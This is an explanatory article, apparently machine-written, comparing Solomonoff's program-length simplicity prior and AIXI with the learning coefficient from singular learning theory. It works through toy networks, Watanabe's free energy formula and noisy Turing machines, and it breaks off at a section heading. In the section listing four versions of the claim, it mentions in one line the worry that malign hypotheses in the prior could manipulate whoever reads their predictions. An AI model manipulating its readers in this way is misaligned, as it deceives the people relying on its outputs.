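# The learning coefficient as a replacement for the Solomonoff simplicity prior

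## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the idea of a simplicity prior

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from and gives shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff published the basic ideas in November 1960 to overcome serious problems in applying Bayes's rule, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later extended the theory to AIXI, an idealised agent that acts as well as predicts. Much theoretical writing about AI takes its formal notion of simplicity from these two constructions, as do several arguments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

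Neural networks, however, adjust parameters instead of working through lists of programs. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, the learning coefficient measures roughly how much of a network's parameter space fits the data almost equally well. Whether it can replace program length depends on what program length was used for.

### Why a learner needs a prior

The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16 can be continued in many ways. The rule "square the position" gives 25 next, while the rule "square the position up to the fourth place, then write zeros" gives 0. Infinitely many rules fit the four numbers equally well, so the data alone cannot determine which one a learner should prefer. Inductive bias is whatever makes the learner prefer one of them. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, draws the general lesson from machine learning that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions,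 which let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

Bayesian statistics puts the learner's bias explicitly in the prior, the probabilities the learner gives to the hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayes's rule then multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, and rescales the results to add up to one. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the ratio between their probabilities is the same in the posterior as in the prior.

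*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) describes several problems with uniform priors, despite their apparent neutrality. For a continuous quantity, the result depends on the choice of parameter. For example, a prior that is uniform over θ is not uniform over the square root of θ. A uniform prior can also make some hypotheses impossible to confirm. Let θ be the fraction of ravens that are black, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After n ravens, all black, the probability that the next k are also black is (n+1)/(n+k+1). When n is large, this is close to one for the next raven, but for any fixed n it falls toward zero as k grows. No number of black ravens makes "all ravens are black" credible, because the prior assigns zero probability to θ = 1.

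No prior can give equal probability to every hypothesis in an infinite list of mutually exclusive ones, so some must get more than others. The traditional advice, Occam's razor, is to favour the simple ones, but following it requires a definition of "simple".

### Program length as the measure of simplicity

Solomonoff's prior defines simplicity in terms of computer programs. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer carrying out one fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can run any program given to it as a string of symbols, much as a laptop does. For a fixed universal Turing machine U, the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits,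 since no program does much better than listing the flips.

The prior comes from feeding U random input. Toss a fair coin for each bit, and the chance of hitting upon one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the chance that the output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p. (It skips any program whose opening part already does the whole job, so as not to count the same thing twice.)

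Suppose that exactly two programs reproduce the data so far. One is 20 bits long and outputs a 0 next; the other is 30 bits long and outputs a 1. Their prior weights are 2^(−20), about one in a million, and 2^(−30), about one in a billion. Both fit the data perfectly, so the posterior keeps the prior ratio of 1,024 to 1, and the predicted probability of a 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next bit is a 1, the short program is ruled out and the long one gets all the posterior weight, despite its lower prior weight.

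If the example instead had 1,024 different 30-bit programs that continue with a 1, each would still have weight 2^(−30), but their total weight would be 2^(−20), and the prediction would be a tie. A continuation can therefore get a high weight from one short program or from a great many long ones. For strings the distinction hardly matters, because a string that many long programs produce also has a fairly short program. This follows from a relation given in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009), that the negative logarithm of M(x) equals K(x) up to a term that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

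*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025) weighs hypotheses, meaning whole probabilistic laws that generate strings, by their share of random code instead of by their shortest description. Its predictions agree with the usual ones up to a constant factor, but its weights on the hypotheses do not, and changing the universal machine can shift those weights by more than any constant factor. The difference between the two weightings matters for the learning coefficient, which is about volume and so is closer to counting programs than to finding the shortest. Lang tentatively suggests an analogy between random code in a universal machine and random parameters in a network architecture, which depends on gradient descent behaving like Bayesian updating.

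### What made the prior attractive

Theorists liked three things about M: its coverage, its error bound, and its near-independence of the machine.

Coverage means that the prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight. The ravens are no longer a problem, because "black for ever" has a very short program. Hutter shows that after n black ravens, the probability that the next one is not black is about 2^(−K(n)), which for most n is at most 1/n. Oddly, M gives a break in the pattern a higher probability at numbers such as 2^20, which have unusually short descriptions, than at an ordinary number of similar size.

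The error bound says that the predictor's total error, over an infinite sequence, stays below the Kolmogorov complexity of the true process times ln 2. The derivation is short. Let μ be the true process, which we assume to be computable, and write M as a weighted mixture of all computable processes in which μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). (The mixture matches the sum over programs up to a constant factor.)

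1. A mixture is at least as large as any one of its terms, so M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every string x.
2. Taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2, however long x is.
3. The expected value of that log ratio over a whole sequence is the sum of the expected log ratios at each step.
4. Each step's expected log ratio is at least as large as a squared distance between the two predictions, M's and μ's. The total of these squared distances therefore cannot exceed K(μ) ln 2.

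For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total error is at most about 693. Since the sequence never ends, the errors must shrink toward zero. Hutter adds that no other reasonable computable prior improves the bound by more than a constant. But the bound does not determine when the errors occur, and it can be very loose. In one of Hutter's examples, the data are a single picture, with a complexity of one million bits, repeated forever. The bound permits up to about a million errors, although the predictor makes only a few more after seeing the picture once.

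The invariance theorem bounds the effect of choosing one universal machine over another. Any universal machine can run a program written for another, with an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter's length, c bits, does not depend on the data, so complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant, and the corresponding weights differ by at most a constant factor.

The constant can be large, though. The two programs in the example above differed in length by 10 bits, so a 50-bit interpreter could reverse which one is shorter. Sterkenburg notes that for any two machines fixed in advance, the difference per symbol vanishes as the sequence grows, but for any given sequence, one can choose machines that make the difference arbitrarily large. Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary, and proposes prepending all existing scientific knowledge to the data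 so that the sequence is no longer short.

Simplicity may also have little to do with the error bound. Sterkenburg (2016) points out in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that a bound of the same form holds for any prior over any countable class of hypotheses. The total error is at most the negative logarithm of the weight the prior gives to the truth, which is 2^(−K(μ)) in Solomonoff's case. The predictor is reliable because the class contains the truth, so the guarantee rests on the assumption that the world is computable, or at least that its probabilities can be approximated from below. On this account the theory cannot justify Occam's razor, because it shows only that a predictor with a built-in assumption is reliable when that assumption holds.

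The argument is sound in the long run, but the size of the weight still matters in the short run, since a learner that gives the truth a weight of 2^(−1,000,000) may take a very long time to find it. Every prior comes with some error bound, so any replacement for the Solomonoff prior should be judged by which functions it gives a high weight.

### AIXI

AIXI is an agent that uses the same prior. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The true environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every program q that could be the environment, keeps those consistent with its history so far, and weighs each by 2^(−ℓ(q)). It then calculates, for each possible action, the expected sum of future rewards up to a fixed horizon, assuming that it will also choose the best action at each later step, and takes the action with the highest total. The planning is ordinary decision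 theory, from the work of Richard Bellman. The weighting comes from Solomonoff, and Hutter describes the inner sum of the AIXI formula as Solomonoff's prior with actions added. The theory is still used as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places "Universal AI" at the far end of the scale of machine intelligence.

### Why nobody can compute them, and Neth's dilemma

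Finding K(x) by search would mean running every program shorter than the best one found so far. Some of these never stop, and no general procedure can tell them from programs that are merely slow. The search gives better and better upper bounds, but nobody can know in general when it has finished. The approximations to M(x) are instead lower bounds that increase towards it. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such values. Sterkenburg explains that the approximations to a prediction eventually converge, but a later one may be further from the truth than an earlier one. AIXI has the same problem because its inner sum runs over the same kind of programs.

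A universal predictor must be uncomputable, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better on it than tossing a coin.

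Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two defences of the Solomonoff prior cannot be used together. The first answers the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. After ten zeros, for example, the continuation with the shortest program is more zeros on a natural machine but ones on a "gruesome" machine. Defenders reply that all Solomonoff priors converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. The second defence answers the objection that nobody can compute the prior, by pointing to computable approximations. But the convergence theorem requires two priors to agree on which events have probability zero. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and a different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. The theorem then does not apply, so the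 two approximations may disagree forever, and shared evidence may even drive them further apart.

One response is to admit only approximations that agree on what is impossible, but all of these would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid. Another is to claim to hold the uncomputable prior itself and use approximations only to calculate, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold such a prior in any meaningful sense. The dilemma doesn't undermine Solomonoff induction as a definition, but it is a reason to doubt that a real system becomes objective by approximating it.

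A trained neural network is a computable learner, so it falls on the computable side of the dilemma. Sterkenburg discusses experiments in which Mingard and colleagues sampled network parameters at random and found that the probability of obtaining a function fell exponentially with its Lempel–Ziv complexity. He finds the result interesting but denies that it makes the network's prior a proxy for the universal one, because any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under a suitable choice of universal machine. One therefore has to study the network's actual bias.

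### Four versions of the claim about the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient may describe that bias. The claim that it replaces program length can mean four things, some much stronger than others.

1. The learning coefficient equals program length, up to a constant or a fixed conversion factor. Arguments about short programs would then carry over to networks largely intact, including the worry that the Solomonoff prior gives much weight to malign hypotheses (those containing agents who predict well in order to influence whoever reads the predictions). A family of functions with short programs and ever higher coefficients would refute this version, and so would the reverse.

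2. Program length bounds the learning coefficient from above. A function with a short program then always has a low coefficient, but a function with a low coefficient may have no short program. One could still argue from "a short program for this exists" to "the learner gives it a good deal of weight". One could not argue from "the learner favours this" to "this is simple".

3. The learning coefficient plays the same part in the posterior. Here the two numbers need not be related at all; each is the price that a hypothesis pays in its own theory. Hutter gives the formula for a smooth model with d parameters. After n observations the data fix each parameter to within about n^(−1/2), so the volume of good parameters shrinks like n^(−d/2), and the cumulative error can grow like (d/2) ln n. In a network with flat directions the learning coefficient takes the place of d/2. The parallel has a visible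 gap, since Solomonoff's price, K(μ) ln 2, is paid once, whereas this one keeps rising with the logarithm of the amount of data.

4. Researchers can measure the learning coefficient where they cannot measure program length. A compressor gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, with no indication of how far off it is, while the learning coefficient is open to estimation in a trained network. This could be true even if the other three versions were false. But then the estimate would be of something other than program length, and anyone who used it in an argument about short programs would have to supply the missing link.

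## What the learning coefficient measures

All four claims require a precise explanation of the learning coefficient, which starts with a network's parameters. A neural network is a function f(x, w) that computes an output from an input x, such as an image, and a list of adjustable numbers w, its parameters. Training changes only the parameters. Large networks have billions of them, but networks with one or two are enough to show how the learning coefficient behaves.

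### Loss, KL divergence and the posterior

A network becomes a statistical model once its output is a probability distribution p(y|x, w) over possible answers y. Language models produce such a distribution directly, over the next word or piece of a word. If the network outputs a single number, statisticians usually add normally distributed noise around it. Suppose that n examples, each an input with its answer, come independently from a true distribution q. The network's loss on them is

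Lₙ(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, w)

where the logarithm, as everywhere below, is the natural one. A network that gave the actual answers high probability has a low loss.

As the amount of data grows, the loss approaches a value L(w), which is the sum of the entropy of the true distribution and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K(w). The entropy is the unpredictability that no model could remove. The divergence is the average, over the true distribution, of log(q(y|x)/p(y|x, w)). It is zero if the network's probabilities are right and positive otherwise. (K also commonly stands for Kolmogorov complexity, which is a different quantity.) For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 60%, the divergence is about 0.02. Over 1,000 tosses this adds up to about 20, so the likelihood under the true probabilities is typically about e^20, or several hundred million, times the likelihood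 under the model. For a network with normal noise of variance one, K(w) is half the mean squared difference between the network's output and the correct function.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior density φ(w) over parameters. After n examples, its posterior density is proportional to φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)). If we ignore chance fluctuations and a factor common to all parameters, this is φ(w) e^(−nK(w)). Parameters with K(w) far above 1/n have lost nearly all their weight, while those far below it have lost almost none. The important quantities are therefore the volume of parameter space where K(w) is below about 1/n and how fast that volume shrinks as n grows.

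### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics covers regular models, in which different parameters always give different distributions and every small change to the parameters changes the distribution to first order. K(w) then has a single minimum with a bowl shape around it, as in ordinary linear regression.

Neural networks break both conditions. A two-layer linear network with one weight per layer outputs w₁w₂x. The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both compute 6x, as does every other pair on the curve w₁w₂ = 6. In a larger network, a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, so its incoming weights can take any value. If it has 100 incoming weights, K(w) is flat in 100 directions. A parameter is degenerate if the loss stays flat or rises unusually slowly in some direction around it, and a model with degenerate parameters is singular. The mathematician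 Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to extend Bayesian statistics to these models.

Some degeneracy is the same for every solution a network can reach. With the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, one can double the incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones without changing the output. Daniel Murfet, who applies the theory to deep learning, called these symmetries fairly boring in the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If they were the only degeneracies, one could drop the redundant directions and count the rest. The theory is interesting because degeneracy can also differ from one solution to another. A solution that leaves 50 hidden units unused has many more flat directions than one that needs them all, even if both fit the data equally well.

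### The volume exponent

Let V(ε) be the prior volume of all parameters with K(w) below a tolerance ε. Provided that K is analytic (it equals its own Taylor series near each point) and the prior is smooth and positive, the volume follows a simple law as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so many almost-right parameters remain. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents this as the theory's version of the idea that learning tends toward simple solutions, where "simple" means a small λ rather than few parameters.

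Four tiny networks illustrate the law. In each, the correct output is always zero, and every parameter has a uniform prior between −1 and 1. The inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 2, which cancels the factor of 1/2 in the formula for K.

- One layer with one weight outputs wx, so K = w². The condition w² < ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), and λ = 1/2.
- Two layers that share one weight output w²x, so K = w⁴. The interval now has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. The bottom of the curve is flatter, so more weights are nearly right.
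- Two layers with a weight each output w₁w₂x, so K = w₁²w₂². The exact solutions form a cross, made up of the two axes. Parameters with |w₁w₂| < ε^(1/2) fill a share ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) of the square. The exponent is 1/2, and the extra logarithm makes m = 2.
- One layer with two inputs outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so K = w₁² + w₂². This model is regular. The condition K < ε gives a disc of area πε, and λ = 1.

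| K(w) | λ | m | Share of parameters with K below 0.0001 | Share with K below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 3.2% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.79% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |

The two networks with two separate weights have the same number of parameters, but at the smaller tolerance, the singular one has about 10,000 times as large a volume of nearly correct parameter settings.

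All regular models follow the same pattern as the disc. With d parameters, K looks like a sum of d squares near its minimum, so the region K < ε is a d-dimensional ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to ε^(1/2). Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), which gives λ = d/2.

The learning coefficient λ of a singular model is at most d/2 if the prior is positive at the solution. K is smooth and has its minimum at the solution, so it grows no faster than a constant multiple of the squared distance from it. The region K < ε therefore contains a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/2), and its volume cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2). Degenerate directions make the region larger than the ball and lower λ. In Murfet's example, a loss with ten variables that is a sum of only eight squares has λ = 4 instead of 5. The unused hidden unit with 100 free incoming weights lowers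 the upper bound on λ by 50.

Counting flat directions can give the wrong λ. At the centre of the cross, every second derivative of w₁²w₂² is zero, so both directions count as flat and the effective dimension comes out as zero, although λ is 1/2. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) describes the general method, which relies on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities. The method changes coordinates so that K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on, and tracks how the change stretches volume. If the stretching contributes a factor |uⱼ|^(hⱼ) for each coordinate, then λ is the smallest of the values (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it.

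The cross is already in this form. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2, and m = 2. For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ turns K into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies volume by |u₁|. The first coordinate then gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the same value as for the disc. Finding such coordinate changes is usually infeasible for large networks. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) give an exact algorithm for polynomial models with two parameters and show that adding layers which reuse the same weights can lower λ. The simplest case is a chain of r layers that share one weight. Its output is w^r x, so if the correct output is zero, λ = 1/(2r). For ten layers, λ = 1/20.

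The exponent λ can also be read in bits, which makes it easier to compare with program length. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, point out that specifying a region of relative volume V takes −log₂ V bits. Halving a small error tolerance ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so specifying the parameters that still qualify takes about λ more bits. This makes λ a rate, in bits per halving of the error, unlike a program's length, which is a total number of bits.

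### What λ depends on

The same network can have different learning coefficients for different data. The network with output w²x has λ = 1/4 if the correct output is zero. If the correct output is x, the solutions are w = 1 and w = −1, and K grows quadratically around each, so λ = 1/2. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 whatever the true distribution is. In a singular model, λ is a property of the model, true distribution and prior together, so a function by itself has no learning coefficient.

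Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Such a change stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which doesn't affect the exponent. This resembles the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity, but it doesn't cover substitutions that lack a smooth inverse. For example, substituting v² for w, which has no smooth inverse at zero, turns K = w² into v⁴. A prior uniform in v then gives λ = 1/4, while a prior uniform in w gave 1/2. The same substitution turns one layer into two layers with a shared weight, so someone who chooses an architecture can change λ without changing which functions the network can compute.

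The prior affects λ when it is zero at the degenerate points. Watanabe's example is Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that does not depend on how the model is parameterised. It is zero at singularities and makes λ at least d/2. For the network w²x, it is proportional to |w|, which raises λ from 1/4 to 1/2. The advantage of degenerate solutions therefore depends on a prior that gives them positive density, as the usual priors for neural networks do.

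### The local learning coefficient

V(ε) is the volume of nearly correct parameters across the whole parameter space, but a trained network has one particular setting w*. The local learning coefficient λ(w*) is the same exponent, calculated from the volume of parameters in a small ball around w* that have a loss less than ε above L(w*). The ball must be small enough that no parameter in it has a lower loss than w*. Because loss is measured relative to L(w*), the definition also works when w* is only a local minimum.

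The global coefficient is the smallest of the local coefficients over all exact solutions. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) points out that the local coefficients can differ even though K is zero at every exact solution. For example, let the output be w²(w − 1)x and the correct output zero, with the same inputs as before. Then K = w⁴(w − 1)², and the exact solutions are w = 0 and w = 1. Near w = 0, K behaves like w⁴, so λ(0) = 1/4. Near w = 1, it behaves like (w − 1)², so λ(1) = 1/2. The global coefficient is therefore 1/4.

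In realistic networks nobody can usually derive the local coefficient by hand, but researchers estimate it by sampling parameters around the trained ones.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

The free energy of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of its total posterior weight, before one divides by the total over all regions:

Fₙ = −log ∫ φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)) dw

The integral runs over the region, and a lower free energy means a higher weight. Watanabe's formula describes how the free energy grows. For a region around a solution w* that is at least as degenerate as any equally good solution near it,

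Fₙ ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

up to a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. The first term is the loss of the best parameter in the region, summed over the examples. The rest comes from the volume. After n examples, the parameters that still count are roughly those with a K less than 1/n above that of w*. They fill a volume proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), whose negative logarithm is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The case K = w² is easy to check. The integral of e^(−nw²) is very nearly √(π/n), and its negative logarithm is ½ log n − 0.57.

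The multiplicity m has a small effect. At a million samples, log n is 13.8 and log log n is 2.6, so raising m from 1 to 2 multiplies a region's weight by about 14. The short form nL + λ log n omits this effect.

For a regular model, the formula gives a penalty of (d/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, is based on this penalty. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues warn that using the criterion on singular models can lead to the wrong choice, because it penalizes redundant parameters.

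The learning coefficient λ also determines how a Bayesian learner's prediction error shrinks with more data. Levine states that after n examples, the expected error on a new one, measured as a KL divergence, is about λ/n. Summed over a growing data set, these errors come to about λ log n. A learner with λ = 50 accumulates about 691 nats of error over a million examples, close to Solomonoff's upper bound of 693 for a process of 1,000 bits. Over a trillion examples, the learner's total doubles, while Solomonoff's bound stays at 693.

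The formula has conditions.

1. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues describe the extension to other data as an open research direction.

2. The number of samples must be large, and the theory does not fix how large. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, expect the lower-order terms to play a significant part when the learner is inferring programs, and they treat λ as a starting point.

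3. The log-likelihood must be analytic in the parameters and have "relatively finite variance". This means that all optimal parameters give the same distribution, and that the average size of the log-likelihood ratio keeps its fluctuations in check. Models that can represent the truth exactly meet the variance condition automatically. Lau and colleagues say that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

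4. The values of L and λ belong to the distribution that produced the training data. As Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, notes, that distribution is unknown, so nobody can calculate λ from the network alone. Nor does the formula rank solutions by how they would behave on other kinds of input.

5. The learner must be Bayesian. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters downhill on the loss, and the formula is not a theorem about that procedure.

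### How the odds between regions change

Each region's weight is proportional to e^(−Fₙ), so the formula gives the posterior odds between two regions A and B. Up to a factor that does not grow or shrink steadily with n, and leaving out multiplicity,

weight of A / weight of B ≈ e^(−n(L_A − L_B)) × n^(λ_B − λ_A)

Suppose first that the two regions have equally good best parameters, and that A's coefficient is lower by 1/2. The exponential factor is then 1, and the odds in A's favour grow like n^(1/2), which is 100 at ten thousand samples and 1,000 at a million. Local coefficients in large networks can differ by far more than 1/2, and a difference of 10 gives a factor of 10^60 at a million samples.

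At a million samples, a difference of 1/2 in λ contributes a factor of about 1,000 to the posterior odds, which is about what a program gains under the Solomonoff prior by being ten bits shorter. At a trillion samples, the same difference contributes a factor of a million, or about twenty bits. A unit of λ therefore has no fixed value in bits of program length, because its effect in bits grows with the logarithm of the number of samples.

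Now suppose that A fits slightly worse, with a loss higher by 0.001, but has a λ lower by 10. The worse fit lowers A's relative log weight by 0.001n, and its greater degeneracy raises it by 10 log n. The two effects are equal at about 117,000 samples. Before that, A has more weight despite being less accurate. Its advantage is greatest at 10,000 samples, where the increase of 92 exceeds the decrease of 10 by 82, for odds of more than 10^35 to 1. On the formula alone, the odds reverse abruptly, from about 440 to 1 for A at 110,000 samples to 2,100 to 1 against it at 125,000.

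The crossing point is a rough estimate. The difference of 0.001 is an average, and chance variation in a particular data set can easily move the crossing by 15,000 samples or more. The constant factors that the formula leaves out also move it.

Murfet and Troiani likewise conclude that a wrong program with a low learning coefficient can dominate a correct one at small to moderate n. As data arrive, the posterior of a regular model gathers steadily around one point, while that of a singular model can move suddenly from a crude, degenerate solution to a more accurate and less degenerate one. Murfet told AXRP that the asymptotic formula alone could not establish that such jumps happen in real systems, even small ones, because its lower-order terms are unknown.

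### Exact solutions keep their odds

When two individual functions, or two individual parameter settings, both fit the data perfectly, a Bayesian learner's odds between them stay fixed as more data arrive, even if one is simpler. The same is true of two programs that both reproduce the data under the Solomonoff prior.

In the network with output w²(w − 1)x, the settings w = 0 and w = 1 compute the same function, so they have the same likelihood on any data set. Under a uniform prior, their posterior densities are therefore equal after any number of examples. But the regions around them have different posterior weights. After n examples, these are about 1.81 n^(−1/4) around w = 0 and 1.77 n^(−1/2) around w = 1, apart from a common factor and chance fluctuations. The odds favor the region around w = 0 by roughly 10 to 1 after 10,000 examples and 100 to 1 after 100 million.

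After 10,000 examples, the data have ruled out all settings except those within about 0.1 of zero or about 0.01 of one. Nearly all the remaining settings are slightly wrong. At w = 0.1, for instance, the network outputs −0.009x instead of zero, an error too small to detect with 10,000 noisy examples. The data haven't favoured either exact solution over the other, but they have ruled out fewer of the settings near zero than near one.

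Regions are still the right thing to compare when predicting what a network drawn from the posterior will be like. With continuous parameters, the chance of drawing an exact solution is usually zero, so a drawn network is a near-copy of some solution. Which region it falls in can matter in practice because, as Levine stresses, two mechanisms may agree on all the training data and disagree on other inputs. The posterior can favour one of them even when no training example distinguishes them. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection, a term from Watanabe.

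The effect depends on having a continuum of nearby parameter settings. On a digital computer each parameter can take only finitely many values, so with enough data the learner would rule out every setting that was not exactly right, and the odds between regions would stop changing. The odds would then equal the ratio of the total prior weights of the exactly right settings in each region. Each total is much like the sum over programs in Solomonoff's prior.

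## Noisy Turing machines: program length against the learning coefficient

A Turing machine's program has a length but no learning coefficient (λ), because the possible programs form a discrete set. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) lets a universal machine misread each entry of a program with some probability, so that the program and its slightly noisy versions form a continuous region. The program then has both a length and a λ, and one can try to prove how the two are related.

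The setting is program synthesis, which means inferring a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The learner is Bayesian, as in Solomonoff's theory, but its prior covers noisy programs and has no explicit penalty for length.

### From a code to a space of noisy codes

A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. A head sits over one square, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. The machine's program, or code, is a table with one row for each combination of symbol and state, so a machine with N symbols and M states has MN rows. Each row gives the symbol to write, the state to enter next, and whether the head moves left, moves right or stays.

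The noisy version takes four steps to build.

1. Write the table on one tape of a universal machine. To simulate a step, the universal machine scans the rows, finds the one that matches the current symbol and state, and carries out its three instructions.
2. Replace each instruction with a probability distribution over the values it could have. "Enter state accept" might become "accept with probability 0.99, reject with probability 0.01". Ordinary codes are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.
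3. Let the universal machine draw a fresh sample every time it uses an instruction. Two uses of the same instruction can therefore give different values.
4. Start from a definite input x, simulate t steps, and take the probability of each final state y. This gives a statistical model p(y|x, w), where w is the list of all the probabilities in the table.

An instruction with k possible values needs k − 1 parameters, because its probabilities add up to one. Each row therefore needs (N − 1) + (M − 1) + 2 = M + N parameters, and the whole table needs MN(M + N). For three symbols and two states, that is 30 parameters. The universal machine takes finitely many samples in t steps, so p(y|x, w) is a polynomial in the parameters, and singular learning theory applies to it.

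One technical choice affects every value of λ below. If the correct answer is certain and a noisy code gets it wrong with probability ε, then K is −log(1 − ε), or roughly ε. Murfet and Troiani instead mix a small, fixed amount of coin tossing into both the true answers and the model's answers. Near a correct code, K then grows like the square of the error probability, and has the same learning coefficient as the polynomial

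H(w) = Σ q(x) P(wrong | x, w)²

where q(x) is the probability of input x. Without the coin tossing, every coefficient at a correct code would be twice as large, so the comparisons between codes would come out the same way. The squared law does need a lot of data, however. It applies only to error probabilities well below the amount of coin tossing, and the posterior narrows to that range only when the data set is large enough to contain many tossed answers.

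### Why a short program has a low λ

Clift and colleagues define the Kolmogorov complexity c(q) of a synthesis problem q as the smallest value of M′N′ among Turing machines that solve the problem exactly, where M′ is the number of states a machine uses and N′ is the number of symbols it uses. This is the fewest transition-table rows that a solution needs. If the problem is to print a given string from an empty tape, and t is large enough, c(q) agrees with ordinary Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant factor that depends only on the universal machine.

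Their Theorem 4.1 states that

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c(q)

where λ is the learning coefficient of the whole problem, and M and N count all the states and symbols available.

The proof rests on unused rows. Take the most economical solution. It never meets a combination of symbol and state outside its own M′N′ rows, so the universal machine never carries out an instruction from the others. Those rows can hold any probabilities at all without changing a single output. The exact solutions therefore include a large flat region, in which the used rows are fixed and everything else is free. Only M′N′(M + N) directions lead out of this region, and each adds at most 1/2 to λ. (The value of 1/2 presupposes that K grows like a squared distance, as it does with the coin tossing. For the plain −log form of K, which the 2021 paper uses, the same argument gives only a bound twice as large.)

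For example, a table with ten symbols and ten states has 100 rows and 2,000 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = 1,000. If a machine with three states and four symbols solves the problem, it uses 12 rows, so λ is at most 120.

The Solomonoff prior favours short programs for a similar reason. With ordinary codes, each row of this table can be filled in 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 ways, so a random table matches the 12 necessary rows with probability 300^(−12), or about 2^(−99). A shorter program fixes fewer rows, so a larger share of the tables implement it. In the noisy space, the learner must also estimate how reliable the 12 rows are, which adds a penalty that keeps growing with the amount of data.

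The factor M + N weakens the bound because it includes states and symbols that the program never uses. If the table allowed 20 of each, the same 12 rows would give a bound of 240. Part of this increase reflects a real increase in λ. An instruction with k wrong values, each of which spoils the answer, adds k/2 to λ because the probabilities of all k values must be small at once.

The bound can also be very loose. Clift and colleagues studied a problem called detectA, in which the machine must accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A and reject it otherwise. A machine that uses all three symbols (A, B and blank) and both states has six rows, so the theorem gives λ ≤ 15, the same bound as for a regular model with 30 parameters. But they found a noisy solution inside a 14-dimensional family of exact solutions, which lowers the bound to (30 − 14)/2 = 8. When they sampled noisy codes from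 the posterior, their estimates of λ ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the maximum string length and the sampler settings. For a second problem, checking whether a string has as many As as Bs, the known machine has 24 rows and the theorem gives λ ≤ 120, while the estimates were about 4.

The paper describes these as rough estimates. They come from data sets of 100 or 200 examples, and the standard deviation for detectA was as high as 3.5, but the gap between 4 and 120 is still large. In this setting, then, we can infer a low λ from a short program. The theorem doesn't support inferring a short program from a low λ, and error correction is a reason to expect that inference to fail.

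### Error correction separates the two measures

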